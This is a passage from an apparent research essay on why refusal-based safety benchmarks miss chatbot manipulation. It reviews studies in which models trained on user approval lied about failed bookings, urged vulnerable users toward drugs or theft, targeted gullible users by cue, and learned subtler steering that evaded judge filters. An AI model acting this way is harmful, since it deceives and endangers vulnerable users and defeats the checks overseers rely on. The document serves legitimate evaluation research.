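$$R_{\text{manip}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{users}},\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[M(x,y)\big].$$

$D_{\text{harm}}$ is a collection of dangerous requests, and $D_{\text{users}}$ is the mix of conversations that people really have. A model could refuse every request that resembles one in $D_{\text{harm}}$ and manipulate the user in every other conversation. Its average over $D_{\text{harm}}$ would be 0. If one real conversation in a thousand resembles a request in $D_{\text{harm}}$, its average over $D_{\text{users}}$ would be at least 0.999.

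$C$ and $M$ measure different things, so a harmful-query test could miss manipulation even if both averages used the same conversations. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request and tells the user that nobody else would put up with them. The judge records a refusal, so $C=0$, but the reply is manipulative, so $M=1$.

It is possible for a model to refuse harmful queries reliably and still manipulate users. However, training may make models that refuse reliably also tend to treat users well. If so, a low attack success rate would be some evidence of a low manipulation rate, but showing that the two are linked requires evidence from outside the harmful-query test.

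### What the list of questions leaves out

In a harmful-query test, the user asks for something harmful, and the model can prevent the harm by refusing. Suppose instead that a widow asks a company's chatbot how to cancel her late husband's subscription, and it replies that he would have wanted her to keep it. She asked for nothing a model should refuse, and refusing to help her cancel would only make things worse.

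Most of these tests also score a single reply, but manipulation can build up slowly. A model might agree that a user's friend was thoughtless, later bring up two older slights, and finally suggest that the friend has never cared. Even if a model had only a 5% chance of manipulating the user in each reply, independently of the others, about 64% of conversations with 20 replies would contain manipulation. Some jailbreak tests last several turns, but in those the user keeps steering towards something dangerous.

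Each sentence in a manipulative conversation may be harmless on its own. A chatbot might tell a lonely person "Your sister hasn't called this week", "You've said she is often busy" and "I'm always here", and all three may be true. Together, they can persuade the person that the chatbot is better company than their family, yet a judge looking for dangerous content would find none.

Users' own words can hide danger in the same way. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company where most of them work. One user devised a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and Ash's safety classifier did not flag it when the user later wrote only in the code. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), 54.8% of harmful responses came in the early stages of a crisis, when people show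 distress indirectly.

The effect of a reply also depends on who reads it. A false deadline may only annoy an experienced investor, but it could cost someone in a manic episode their savings. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had three leading models answer everyday questions about health and money. An LLM judge rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 7. It gave them about 5 ("safe") without information about the user, but gave the same answers about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was shown the profile of a highly vulnerable user.

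Kempermann and colleagues then included up to five facts about the user with each question so that the models could adapt their advice, but the gap remained. They rated advice in general, not manipulation, and did not formally check the judge against human experts, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

Some harm appears only after the conversation ends. A chatbot that encourages a student to check every paragraph with it may raise the student's marks this term but leave them unable to write alone a year later. Akbulut and colleagues argue that benchmarks have a related limit, because a model's answers to fixed prompts cannot show whether anyone's view changed.

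### A rare harm in a small sample

Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, the same share as in one experiment on models trained for user approval. The chatbot manipulates 80% of these users and nobody else. If each user has one conversation, the overall manipulation rate is $0.02 \times 0.80 = 0.016$, or 1.6%. In a million conversations, the chatbot would manipulate 16,000 people.

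A tester who reads 200 randomly chosen conversations has a chance of

$$(1-0.016)^{200} \approx 0.04$$

of seeing no manipulation at all. So the sample misses the problem entirely about 4% of the time, and on average it contains only about three cases. A list of dangerous questions without user traits misses it every time, whether the list has 200 questions or 200,000, because it never includes a vulnerable person asking for ordinary help. If the tester could identify vulnerable users in advance, three conversations with them would reveal at least one case more than 99% of the time.

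Choosing the right conversations can therefore matter more than collecting many of them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives some evidence of this from real products. The researchers predicted how often a new model would produce disallowed content after release, using either simulated deployment or deliberately challenging prompts. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories. It was more accurate in all four categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only two of the five where it had changed less.

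*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even tests that resemble deployment cannot reliably measure behaviour that is rare enough. To partly address this problem, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But a forecast based only on dangerous questions would still leave out the vulnerable users in the example.

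### How a judge's false alarms hide the signal

Now suppose that the tester uses an LLM judge instead of reading the 200 conversations. The judge catches every case of manipulation but also flags 3% of harmless conversations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for the share that a judge will flag on average:

$$p = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0).$$

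Here $\theta$ is the true rate, $q_1$ is the share of real cases that the judge catches, and $q_0$ is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly clears. With $\theta=0.016$, $q_1=1$ and $q_0=0.97$, the judge flags 4.55% of conversations, or about nine out of 200, of which six are false alarms. A model that never manipulates anyone would average six flags and get nine or more about 15% of the time, so the tester could not confidently tell the two models apart.

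Lee and colleagues show how to correct for such errors by solving the formula for $\theta$. The correction requires estimates of the judge's error rates, which testers get by having people label some conversations. With 300 hand-labelled harmless conversations, the margin of error on a 3% false-alarm rate is about 1.9 percentage points, which is more than the 1.6% the tester wants to detect. Narrowing it to half a point would take about 4,500 such conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction can greatly amplify bias if the judge is weak and testers assume it makes the same errors on two different models.

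With only nine flags, a person could read them all. Stamatis and colleagues combined a judge with human review in this way to look for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. In a random sample of 600 conversations, the judge flagged 11, including all six that clinicians confirmed and five that were false. It correctly cleared 99.2% of the conversations without such risk. Clinicians can review 11 conversations, but reviewing flags for manipulation would be harder because lay raters and experts often disagree about borderline cases, and a million conversations in the invented example would produce about 45,500 flags.

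### Verdicts that change with the benchmark and the judge

The choice of judge and questions can also change a test's result on refusal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues examined whether fine-tuning on harmless material makes models less safe. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models on tasks such as school mathematics, then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests from four sources.

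The clearest example is an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. By the end of training, it gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on a set of plainly harmful requests from BeaverTails. A developer could report that the training had made the model safer or more dangerous, depending on the test.

Changing the judge had a similar effect. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which labels answers as safe or unsafe, with the SORRY-Bench judge, which labels them as compliance or refusal. As they trained the smallest Llama model on general instructions, Llama Guard often labeled more of its answers safe while the SORRY-Bench judge labeled more of them compliance. A model can give a safe answer without refusing, so the two judges partly measure different things.

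Some of Llama Guard's verdicts were wrong. Training on multiple-choice science questions taught models to answer in single letters, and they kept doing so when given dangerous requests. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. For a Qwen model with four billion parameters, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

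The problem is not limited to these small models. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied only its instructions. Across 12 versions of the instructions, the measured rate of harmful answers changed by up to 24.2 percentage points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results.

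Current commercial models' results also depend on the benchmark. Stamatis and colleagues gave six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, plainly unsafe requests, and all responded appropriately nearly every time. On another test, about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, the same models produced potentially harmful content in 18% to 52% of their answers. If results on one list of harmful requests predict results on another this poorly, they are an even poorer guide to manipulation.

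### The shallow-alignment hypothesis

Safety training may change little besides refusal, which is one reason to expect a gap between a model's refusals and its other conduct. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) propose that training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call *shallow safety alignment*. Once a model has written "I cannot", it tends to continue with a refusal, as people do in the text it learned from.

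The researchers tested this on Llama 2 and Gemma models that had received no safety training. On their own, these models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of dangerous requests, respectively. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. When they instead started the safety-trained models' answers with a few words of a harmful reply, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. The next-token probabilities of models with and without safety training also differed most at the start of an answer.

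Ordinary training could easily produce this pattern. People rarely write training examples in which a model starts to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the later part of a harmful answer, so it receives few penalties there.

If the hypothesis is right, safety training would do little to reduce manipulation. A reply to a question about savings does not need to open with a refusal, so the training would leave most of that reply unchanged. Qi and colleagues did not test this, and the models they studied are now old.

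Some evidence also counts against a strong version of the hypothesis. Qi and colleagues themselves trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and this made it more robust to several attacks. Shallowness may therefore be a fault of particular training methods. In *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed the wider research and concluded that the evidence comes from selected models and attacks. They found no proof that safety training changes only style or that all models share one shallow structure.

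*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) suggests that safety training can have deeper effects. The researchers trained models further with reinforcement learning in an environment that could reward harmful behaviour. Two models without safety training learned to exploit the environment heavily, while safety-trained chat models of the same size exploited it little or not at all. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that a model already produces, and safety training had made the harmful behaviour rare. In other environments, however, safety training increased harmful behaviour.

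### Whether good conduct spreads

Defenders of harmful-query tests can reply that a model learns something like a character, so training it to behave well in one area improves its behavior in others. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about health and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than one trained on the usual data on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. Fourteen of the gains and one loss were statistically significant.

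Another version, trained on conversations from many fields, improved from 0.825 to 1.000 on a test of unhealthy emotional reliance, a problem close to manipulation. Its refusal rate on that test also rose, from 7% to 40%, but refusals do not explain the whole gain, because the model also did better where neither version refused. The training caused no measured loss of ability, although refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

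These are strong results, but the researchers rewarded good conduct directly. When they used the same conversations and rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training models in honesty and care than for inferring those qualities from refusals. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average correlation of only 0.107. A common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, more than chance would produce. The scores are therefore related, but one score is of little use for predicting the others.

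Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, studied more directly how refusal spreads. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that gave unsafe answers to over 90% of harmful requests. Training it on safe answers about only harassment or only illegal acts also made it safer in the categories left out of training. Even in the least successful version, the overall rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points. But every test request was harmful, so a general habit of refusing could explain the result. Li and colleagues found a link in the opposite direction. Training against gaslighting made two of their models less likely to comply with dangerous questions.

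Training a model to respond well to some harmful requests does not always improve its responses even to other harmful requests. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a model fine-tuned to give psychologically informed refusals did well on requests like those in its training, but refused only 17% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, down from 59% before fine-tuning.

A model can also behave well on standard questions and badly elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code. In another experiment, they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples, and code-like prompts still brought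 out the bad behaviour. The researchers added the bad data deliberately, so these rates do not apply to ordinary products.

To test the reply directly, researchers could train copies of one model to refuse harmful requests to different degrees, and give a control copy the same amount of unrelated training. They would then measure manipulation in long, ordinary conversations that included vulnerable users, and have people check the judge's labels. If manipulation fell along with the attack success rate, even in conversations without refusals, harmful-query tests would provide evidence about manipulation. If manipulation stayed level while refusals improved, the reply would be wrong for that kind of training. Repeating the comparison across many developers' finished models would show whether any link holds outside the experiment.

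## Models trained on user approval that manipulate and still pass

Li and colleagues made models gaslight by training them on gaslighting conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025; preprint November 2024) that manipulation can also emerge when the training data contain no examples of it. They rewarded a model only when simulated users liked its replies. The model learned to encourage drug use and lie about bookings. When few users would reward such replies, it learned to identify and target those users. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same.

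Developers have reasons to train on user approval. Unlike paid annotators, users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for free, and a model that pleases its users should keep more of them. User feedback could also help a model adapt to each person. Williams and colleagues cite companion chatbot companies that have described using such feedback.

### Turning approval into training

Each round of training starts with a large batch of conversations between the model and simulated users. Each simulated user rates the model's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers use the probability $p(k)$ that it gives to each rating $k$, so the score is an average:

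$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k).$$

If the simulated user gives a 60% probability to a rating of 7 and 40% to a rating of 8, the reply scores 7.4. The researchers count the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and discard the rest.

They then train the model on these labels with *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which uses single replies labelled good or bad and makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. DPO, by contrast, needs pairs of answers, which a product rarely collects. The updated model holds the next batch of conversations, and the cycle repeats until ratings stop rising.

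Because the labels are relative, the best-rated sixteenth of replies in a batch get a thumbs up even if every reply is harmless. Each round therefore pushes the model towards whatever made those replies rated higher than the others.

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for the conversations. The model being trained wrote one reply per conversation in two of the settings and two replies in the others.

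### What Llama learned in four settings

The table describes the four settings and gives the average rating from simulated users before and after training. The therapy ratings come only from users who wanted encouragement.

| Setting | What the user wants | What the model learned | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it | 4.3 | 8.6 |
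| Booking | A ticket, room or table, but the booking tool always fails | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on a risky action | Help deciding whether to do something harmful | To play down the risks | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | An opinion on a political question | To agree with the user's politics, however extreme | 6.8 | 9.6 |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take a little heroin before a food critic's visit. The trained model called it a great idea. It also praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, and told her to keep an eye on the stock so nobody would notice.

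In the booking setting, the user could not see the error message from the booking tool. The model told a couple that it had reserved a table for their anniversary when the booking had failed. At other times it ignored the failure and asked for more details, or suggested that the trip might not be a good idea.

In the advice setting, users had not made up their minds. A simulated transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip one dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The model told the patient to trust their gut and said one missed dose would probably make little difference. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderful, and the model congratulated them.

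These replies fit the definition of manipulation to different degrees. The false booking is plain deception, and the medical reply misrepresents a risk to an undecided patient. On political questions, the model mostly told people what they already believed, which is sycophancy. The therapy replies fall in between, because they use praise to strengthen an urge the user is struggling to resist.

Some of the behaviour spread to settings outside a model's training. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained to give advice also lied about bookings, where its average rating was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model. The models trained on bookings or politics changed much less outside their own settings.

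### Finding the few vulnerable users

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about an addiction wants permission to relapse, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users give good ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others prefer replies that discourage the behaviour. Each conversation begins with notes about the user, like a commercial chatbot's memory. The notes on gameable users suggest that they are gullible or depend too much on the chatbot, and the notes on the others suggest that they think for themselves.

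Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while behaving appropriately with the other 98%.

Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. Both versions send the same message, and the notes about him differ only in his character traits. When the notes describe him as open to feedback, the model praises his courage in admitting the harm and offers to help him explore the causes of his anger. When they describe him as easily led and convinced that the chatbot is never wrong, the model blames his staff and family for being weak. It tells him to yell at them more often and says his wife should be more submissive.

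With gameable users, the average rating rose from 4.3 before training to 6.5 after training with the 2% mix. With the other users, it rose slightly, from 6.8 to 7.1. A model trained only on gameable users averaged 8.6 with them but only 1.4 with the others. The 2% mix therefore produced about half as much gain with gameable users as training on them alone. A blog post by the team, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, reports that the amount of harmful behaviour towards these users hardly depended on how many of them there were. The 2% model's lower rating suggests that its replies nonetheless pleased them less.

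These figures also show why the model needs a cue. Suppose that it cannot tell users apart, and that a share $p$ of them are gameable. Encouraging everyone, as the model trained only on gameable users does, earns a higher average rating than behaving like the original model only if

$$8.61p+1.42(1-p) > 4.30p+6.79(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 0.55. At 2%, encouraging everyone would lower the average from 6.7 to 1.6. Training on approval would then favour good behaviour, unless something in the conversation showed which users would reward bad behaviour.

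Williams and colleagues tested how obvious that cue has to be in populations where half the users were gameable. In one version, the notes had no information about gullibility, but gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with notes about gullibility. Another version had no notes, and the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly. The model had trouble telling the groups apart after one message but did better after a second.

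In the hardest version, gameable users and the others opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by their replies. It often misjudged them, and conversations were harmful 75% of the time with gameable users and 20% of the time with the others. When a smaller share of users is gameable, this uncertainty should make encouragement less rewarding.

In a blog post, the team argues that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data. For example, a model can talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. If this is right, a product with millions of users could supply enough examples even if very few users rewarded harmful replies. The experiments support this only down to a 2% share, and only for simulated groups that had consistent preferences and usually a clear marker.

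A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Researchers usually study backdoors planted by an attacker, but Williams and colleagues point out that personalization can produce something indistinguishable from a backdoor even when there is no attacker. In their experiment, the cue is a description of the person the model is supposed to help.

### What the sycophancy and toxicity tests found

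The researchers gave the trained models three public tests. In the first, the model answers quiz questions, and the score is how much its accuracy changes when the user suggests that an answer is right or wrong. In the second, the model gives feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and the score is how much the feedback changes when the user says, for example, that they like or dislike the work. In the third, RealToxicityPrompts, the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times, and the toxicity score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion. A lower score is better on all three.

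| Version | Sycophancy, answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on a risky action | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The booking model lied to users but scored exactly the same as the original. The advice model scored better than the original on all three tests, even though it had become more likely to lead users into harmful actions. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored within one or two points of the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance in tests of this size.

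The tests did detect a change in two of the models. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy on the quiz questions fell by 8 points for the original model, 15 for the therapy model trained only on gameable users, and 17 for the politics model. Williams and colleagues say that training on user feedback often had no effect on these benchmarks. That is accurate for bookings and for the 2% mix, but it understates the changes in the two most openly sycophantic models. A developer who compared these scores with the original's might have investigated, but would have seen no sign in them that the therapy model was telling people to take heroin.

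The tests missed the 2% model's behaviour mainly because they lacked the cue. A quiz question contains no notes saying that the user depends on the chatbot, so the model responds as it does to the other 98% of users. When a reader of the team's blog post asked what would happen if the tests included the cue, someone predicted in reply that the results would be much more sycophantic and toxic. That experiment would take little work, but a tester would first have to know which cue to add, and the colour experiment shows that it could be almost anything.

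Williams and colleagues' experiment shows that two kinds of standard test can miss manipulation, including a test for sycophancy, which is much closer to manipulation than giving out bomb recipes is. The experiment does not directly show that a model can pass a harmful-query test and still manipulate people, because none of the three tests is of that kind and they did not report an attack success rate on a list of dangerous requests.

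Williams and colleagues came closest to a harmful-query test in a small check on a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users. They asked the model whether a person who had never tried methamphetamine should use it. Without notes about the user, the model strongly advised against it. When they added that the user was overly dependent on the chatbot and took its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug and called its risks myths. If the 2% model behaves the same way, it would probably pass a test made up of dangerous questions without information about the user.

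The therapy model trained only on gameable users might well fail a harmful-query test, because it gave the pharmacist practical help with theft, which such tests count as harmful.

### Safety data improved the scores more than the behaviour

As a first remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. They used two public collections of human judgements about which of two answers is better, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training examples, it barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, though some of the other settings improved slightly.

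In the therapy model trained on gameable users, adding the HH-RLHF safety data lowered the first sycophancy score from 0.21 to 0.06, the second from 0.31 to 0.24 and toxicity from 0.18 to 0.04. All three scores were better than the original model's, but the safety-trained version still encouraged users to harm themselves. A developer choosing between the two versions on these scores would have picked the one with the safety data.

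The likely reason is that the safety data and the user ratings applied to different conversations. General examples of good answers can teach a model how to answer general questions while the ratings still reward it for encouraging gameable users. Safety data about gullible people asking for permission to relapse might work better, but the paper does not test this.

The paper measures neither utility nor over-refusal, so any loss of usefulness from the safety data is unknown. Whatever that loss, the experiment shows that a developer could add safety training and improve the test results without removing the manipulation.

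### Filters that led to subtler manipulation

The second remedy was to have an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it considered harmful before the model could learn from them. Williams and colleagues tried giving the judge a simple instruction, a long list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they used the removed replies as examples of what the model should avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and the benefits of the better versions did not add up when they were combined.

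In one conversation in the booking setting, a user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The booking tool returned an error. The original Llama replied that there was a technical problem and that it would try again. After training on user approval, the model claimed to have found the information and invented dates and a price of $50.

After training with the filter, the model no longer lied. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested that the user watch a short film or a trailer before committing to a whole weekend. It never mentioned the error. Every sentence in that reply could pass as considerate advice, but the reply steered the user away from a booking that the model could not make. The user would eventually have discovered a false booking, but someone who decides not to go may never learn that the tool failed.

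The judge missed this although it could see the error. The researchers had told it that the user could not, and that hiding an error was an example of deception. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole. As long as users reward manipulation, removing one form leaves an incentive for the model to find another that the detector misses.

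The veto failed in therapy and politics for a different reason. The judge detected most harmful replies in those settings, and by the end of training it was vetoing nearly all of the therapy conversations, according to the team's blog post. The model became harmful anyway by learning from the few replies that passed. Suppose a truck driver says he needs cigarettes to stay awake. A reply that urges him to quit might earn a rating of 3, one that promises not to lecture him a 5, and one that calls smoking understandable in his job a 6. A judge might pass all three, but training on the difference between them teaches the model that more approval of smoking earns a better rating. The model can then go on to produce more approving replies that the judge would never have allowed into the training data.

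Filtering out the worst examples is therefore not enough if slightly worse replies consistently get higher ratings than slightly better ones. This pattern would be hard to remove from a large set of ratings because no single example looks wrong.

The same result suggests two defences. A judge that vetoes nearly every therapy conversation could also block those replies before they reach users, and a developer monitoring the veto rate would notice it rising. Neither defence would help much with the booking model, because the judge did not recognize its steering. If only 2% of users were gameable, the veto rate would also give a much weaker warning, since even a perfect judge would veto only about one conversation in fifty.

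Asking the model to reason before it replied did not help either. Williams and colleagues invented a user whose notes said that thousands of doctors were certain he would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. In 19 of 20 attempts, the model's reasoning led it to recommend the drug anyway. Howe and Carroll (2025) later used the same training approach in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* and gave trained models written principles that contradicted what they had learned. The models followed the principles less and less as training progressed.

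### Simulated approval and real approval

Simulated users rated all of these replies, following instructions about what to like. In the therapy setting, the instructions explicitly described gameable users as wanting the chatbot to affirm a harmful decision. The study therefore shows what a model learns if some users give such ratings, but it doesn't measure how many real users do. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority do. They find it plausible that some people reward validation, judge a reply before its consequences appear, or cannot check what the chatbot did. They add that repeatedly deploying a worsening model to real people would be expensive and raise ethical problems.

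Some support comes from a 2024 study with real people, in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who judge their answers to factual and programming questions. The stakes there are lower, and a model usually has no information about individual annotators, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share. A chatbot that remembers its users can adapt to each one. For this reason, Williams and colleagues expect user feedback to be easier to exploit than annotators' feedback.

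Later papers describe the same incentive more generally. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats sycophancy as a way of earning reward without doing what the designers wanted, and cites evidence that it increases during training on human preferences. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimized for people's well-being, argues that encouraging risky actions tends to score well in evaluations that cover only the short term. The concern became less hypothetical in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update. None of this establishes that training on real users' approval would produce the kind of targeting seen in the therapy experiment.

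Two of the settings are also unrealistic because a real booking tool works most of the time, and people who skip their medication do not always feel wonderful afterwards. In the advice setting, that good feeling raises the later ratings, so the reward for encouraging harm is partly built in. Williams and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They suggest a model might learn to recognize people who are likely to have a good experience at first and encourage only them, but they did not test this in the advice setting.

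Another weakness is that the harm scores could exaggerate the difference between the two groups of users. GPT-4o-mini scored most of the behaviour, and for milder problems such as overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if the user was visibly gullible. This scoring rule cannot explain the two replies to Mateo, which give opposite advice, or the separate ratings from simulated users.

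To check that the results did not depend on one small model, the researchers repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour increased significantly in these models too, even though the researchers had spent less effort tuning the training for them, so a quirk of Llama is an unlikely explanation. But all of these models date from 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading ones, which might be less affected by such training or might better identify the users they can influence.

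Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but the process became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with training over one or two. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. For now, the experiment is evidence about manipulation within one or two replies, not about whether training on approval also produces manipulation that builds up over weeks.

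## Manipulation benchmarks with simulated users

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to train models. Other researchers use them to test released models. In a typical benchmark, the model under test plays an assistant, a second model plays a user who brings it a problem, and an LLM judge reads the conversation and scores the assistant's tactics. The scores depend on all three models and on the instructions researchers give them.

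### How CogManip works

*CogManip* contains 1,000 scenarios, 200 in each of five areas: emotional support, unclear rules, public affairs, consumer choices and life planning. In one scenario, a person close to retirement who cannot afford to lose any pension savings must choose between safe deposits and investments that pay more but may fall in value. The researchers wrote a few scenarios by hand, had Gemini 3.1 Pro generate the rest, and removed duplicates and illogical cases.

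Each scenario includes a profile of the user's personality and weaknesses, a situation, an opening question and an objective for the assistant. GPT-4o plays the user. On each turn, the model under test writes a plan and then a reply, and the user sees only the reply.

After four turns, another copy of GPT-4o reads the plans and the replies. It rates each of 15 tactics from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. Some tactics distort information, such as fabrication, faked authority and obfuscation. Others target emotions, such as flattering feedback, false urgency and emotional blackmail. The rest hide the assistant's aims, for example by feigning neutrality or pretending to concede a minor point. The researchers tested 13 models this way, producing 13,000 conversations.

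CogManip's prompt calls the tested model a "dialogue-guiding AI", gives it a "hidden KPI" (a performance target), lists the user's vulnerabilities and forbids it to mention the target. The benchmark therefore mostly measures what a model does when it is given a hidden agenda and a description of the user's weak points. A dishonest company could deploy a chatbot this way, so this behavior is worth measuring. But the scores don't estimate how often the same models manipulate people in ordinary chats.

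### Capable models and high scores

Four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2, averaged above 30 points, and each scored significantly higher than each of the other nine. Most of the differences were large. In three of the five areas, the average conversation scored above 26.5 and contained more than five tactics, or roughly five points per tactic. On the judge's scale, that is a moderate level, with a clear intention and some effect on the user.

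The researchers compared these results with Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between anonymous answers. Of the 12 models with Arena scores, five were above 1,420, and four of those five were the high scorers on manipulation. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had the second-highest Arena score (1,468) but a lower manipulation score. The researchers suggest that greater general ability may increase the potential for manipulation, but conclude from the GPT-5.4 result that training or safety constraints may be able to separate ability from manipulation.

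Following instructions well could produce the same pattern, because a capable model should be better at pursuing any objective, including a hidden one. The scoring method may also have lowered GPT-5.4's score, because the judge looks for evidence of intent in the private plans and GPT-5.4 wrote the shortest plans of the 13 models. But plan length cannot fully explain the scores, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Claude Haiku models wrote longer plans than Gemini 3.1 Pro and still scored lower.

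A later benchmark gives little support to a general link between ability and manipulation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in conversations of up to six turns, usually without a system prompt. It covered a wide range of harmful behaviour, including flattery, encouraging dependence and doing a student's thinking for them. On average, models avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the conversations that tested for it. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 68.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 29.8%. Four open-weight models and Gemini 3.7 Flash took the bottom five places, while the larger proprietary models generally did better. But Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better than Claude Opus 5, so the ranking does not simply follow ability here either.

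### Why flat denial never appeared

CogManip's judge found no cases in the 13,000 conversations of a model denying facts or experiences that the user had described, or refusing to admit an error after the user had pointed it out. Flattering feedback, pretending to share the user's goals and feigned neutrality each averaged more than 3 points. Obfuscation, blaming the user's outlook and encouraging dependence each averaged between 2 and 3.

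The absence of fact denial is striking, especially since its definition includes merely implying that the user misremembered or exaggerated. The researchers suggest that ordinary safety training strongly penalizes blunt gaslighting, so models turn to subtler methods. But the experiment did not compare the same model with and without safety training, so it cannot show what caused the absence.

A simpler explanation is that most users in the scenarios ask for help with a difficult choice and do not dispute what happened, so the assistant has little to deny. It can refuse to admit an error only if the simulated user notices one, and four turns leave little time for that. Denial would also be a poor way to persuade someone who has just asked for advice. A fairer test would include disputes about past events and compare a model before and after safety training.

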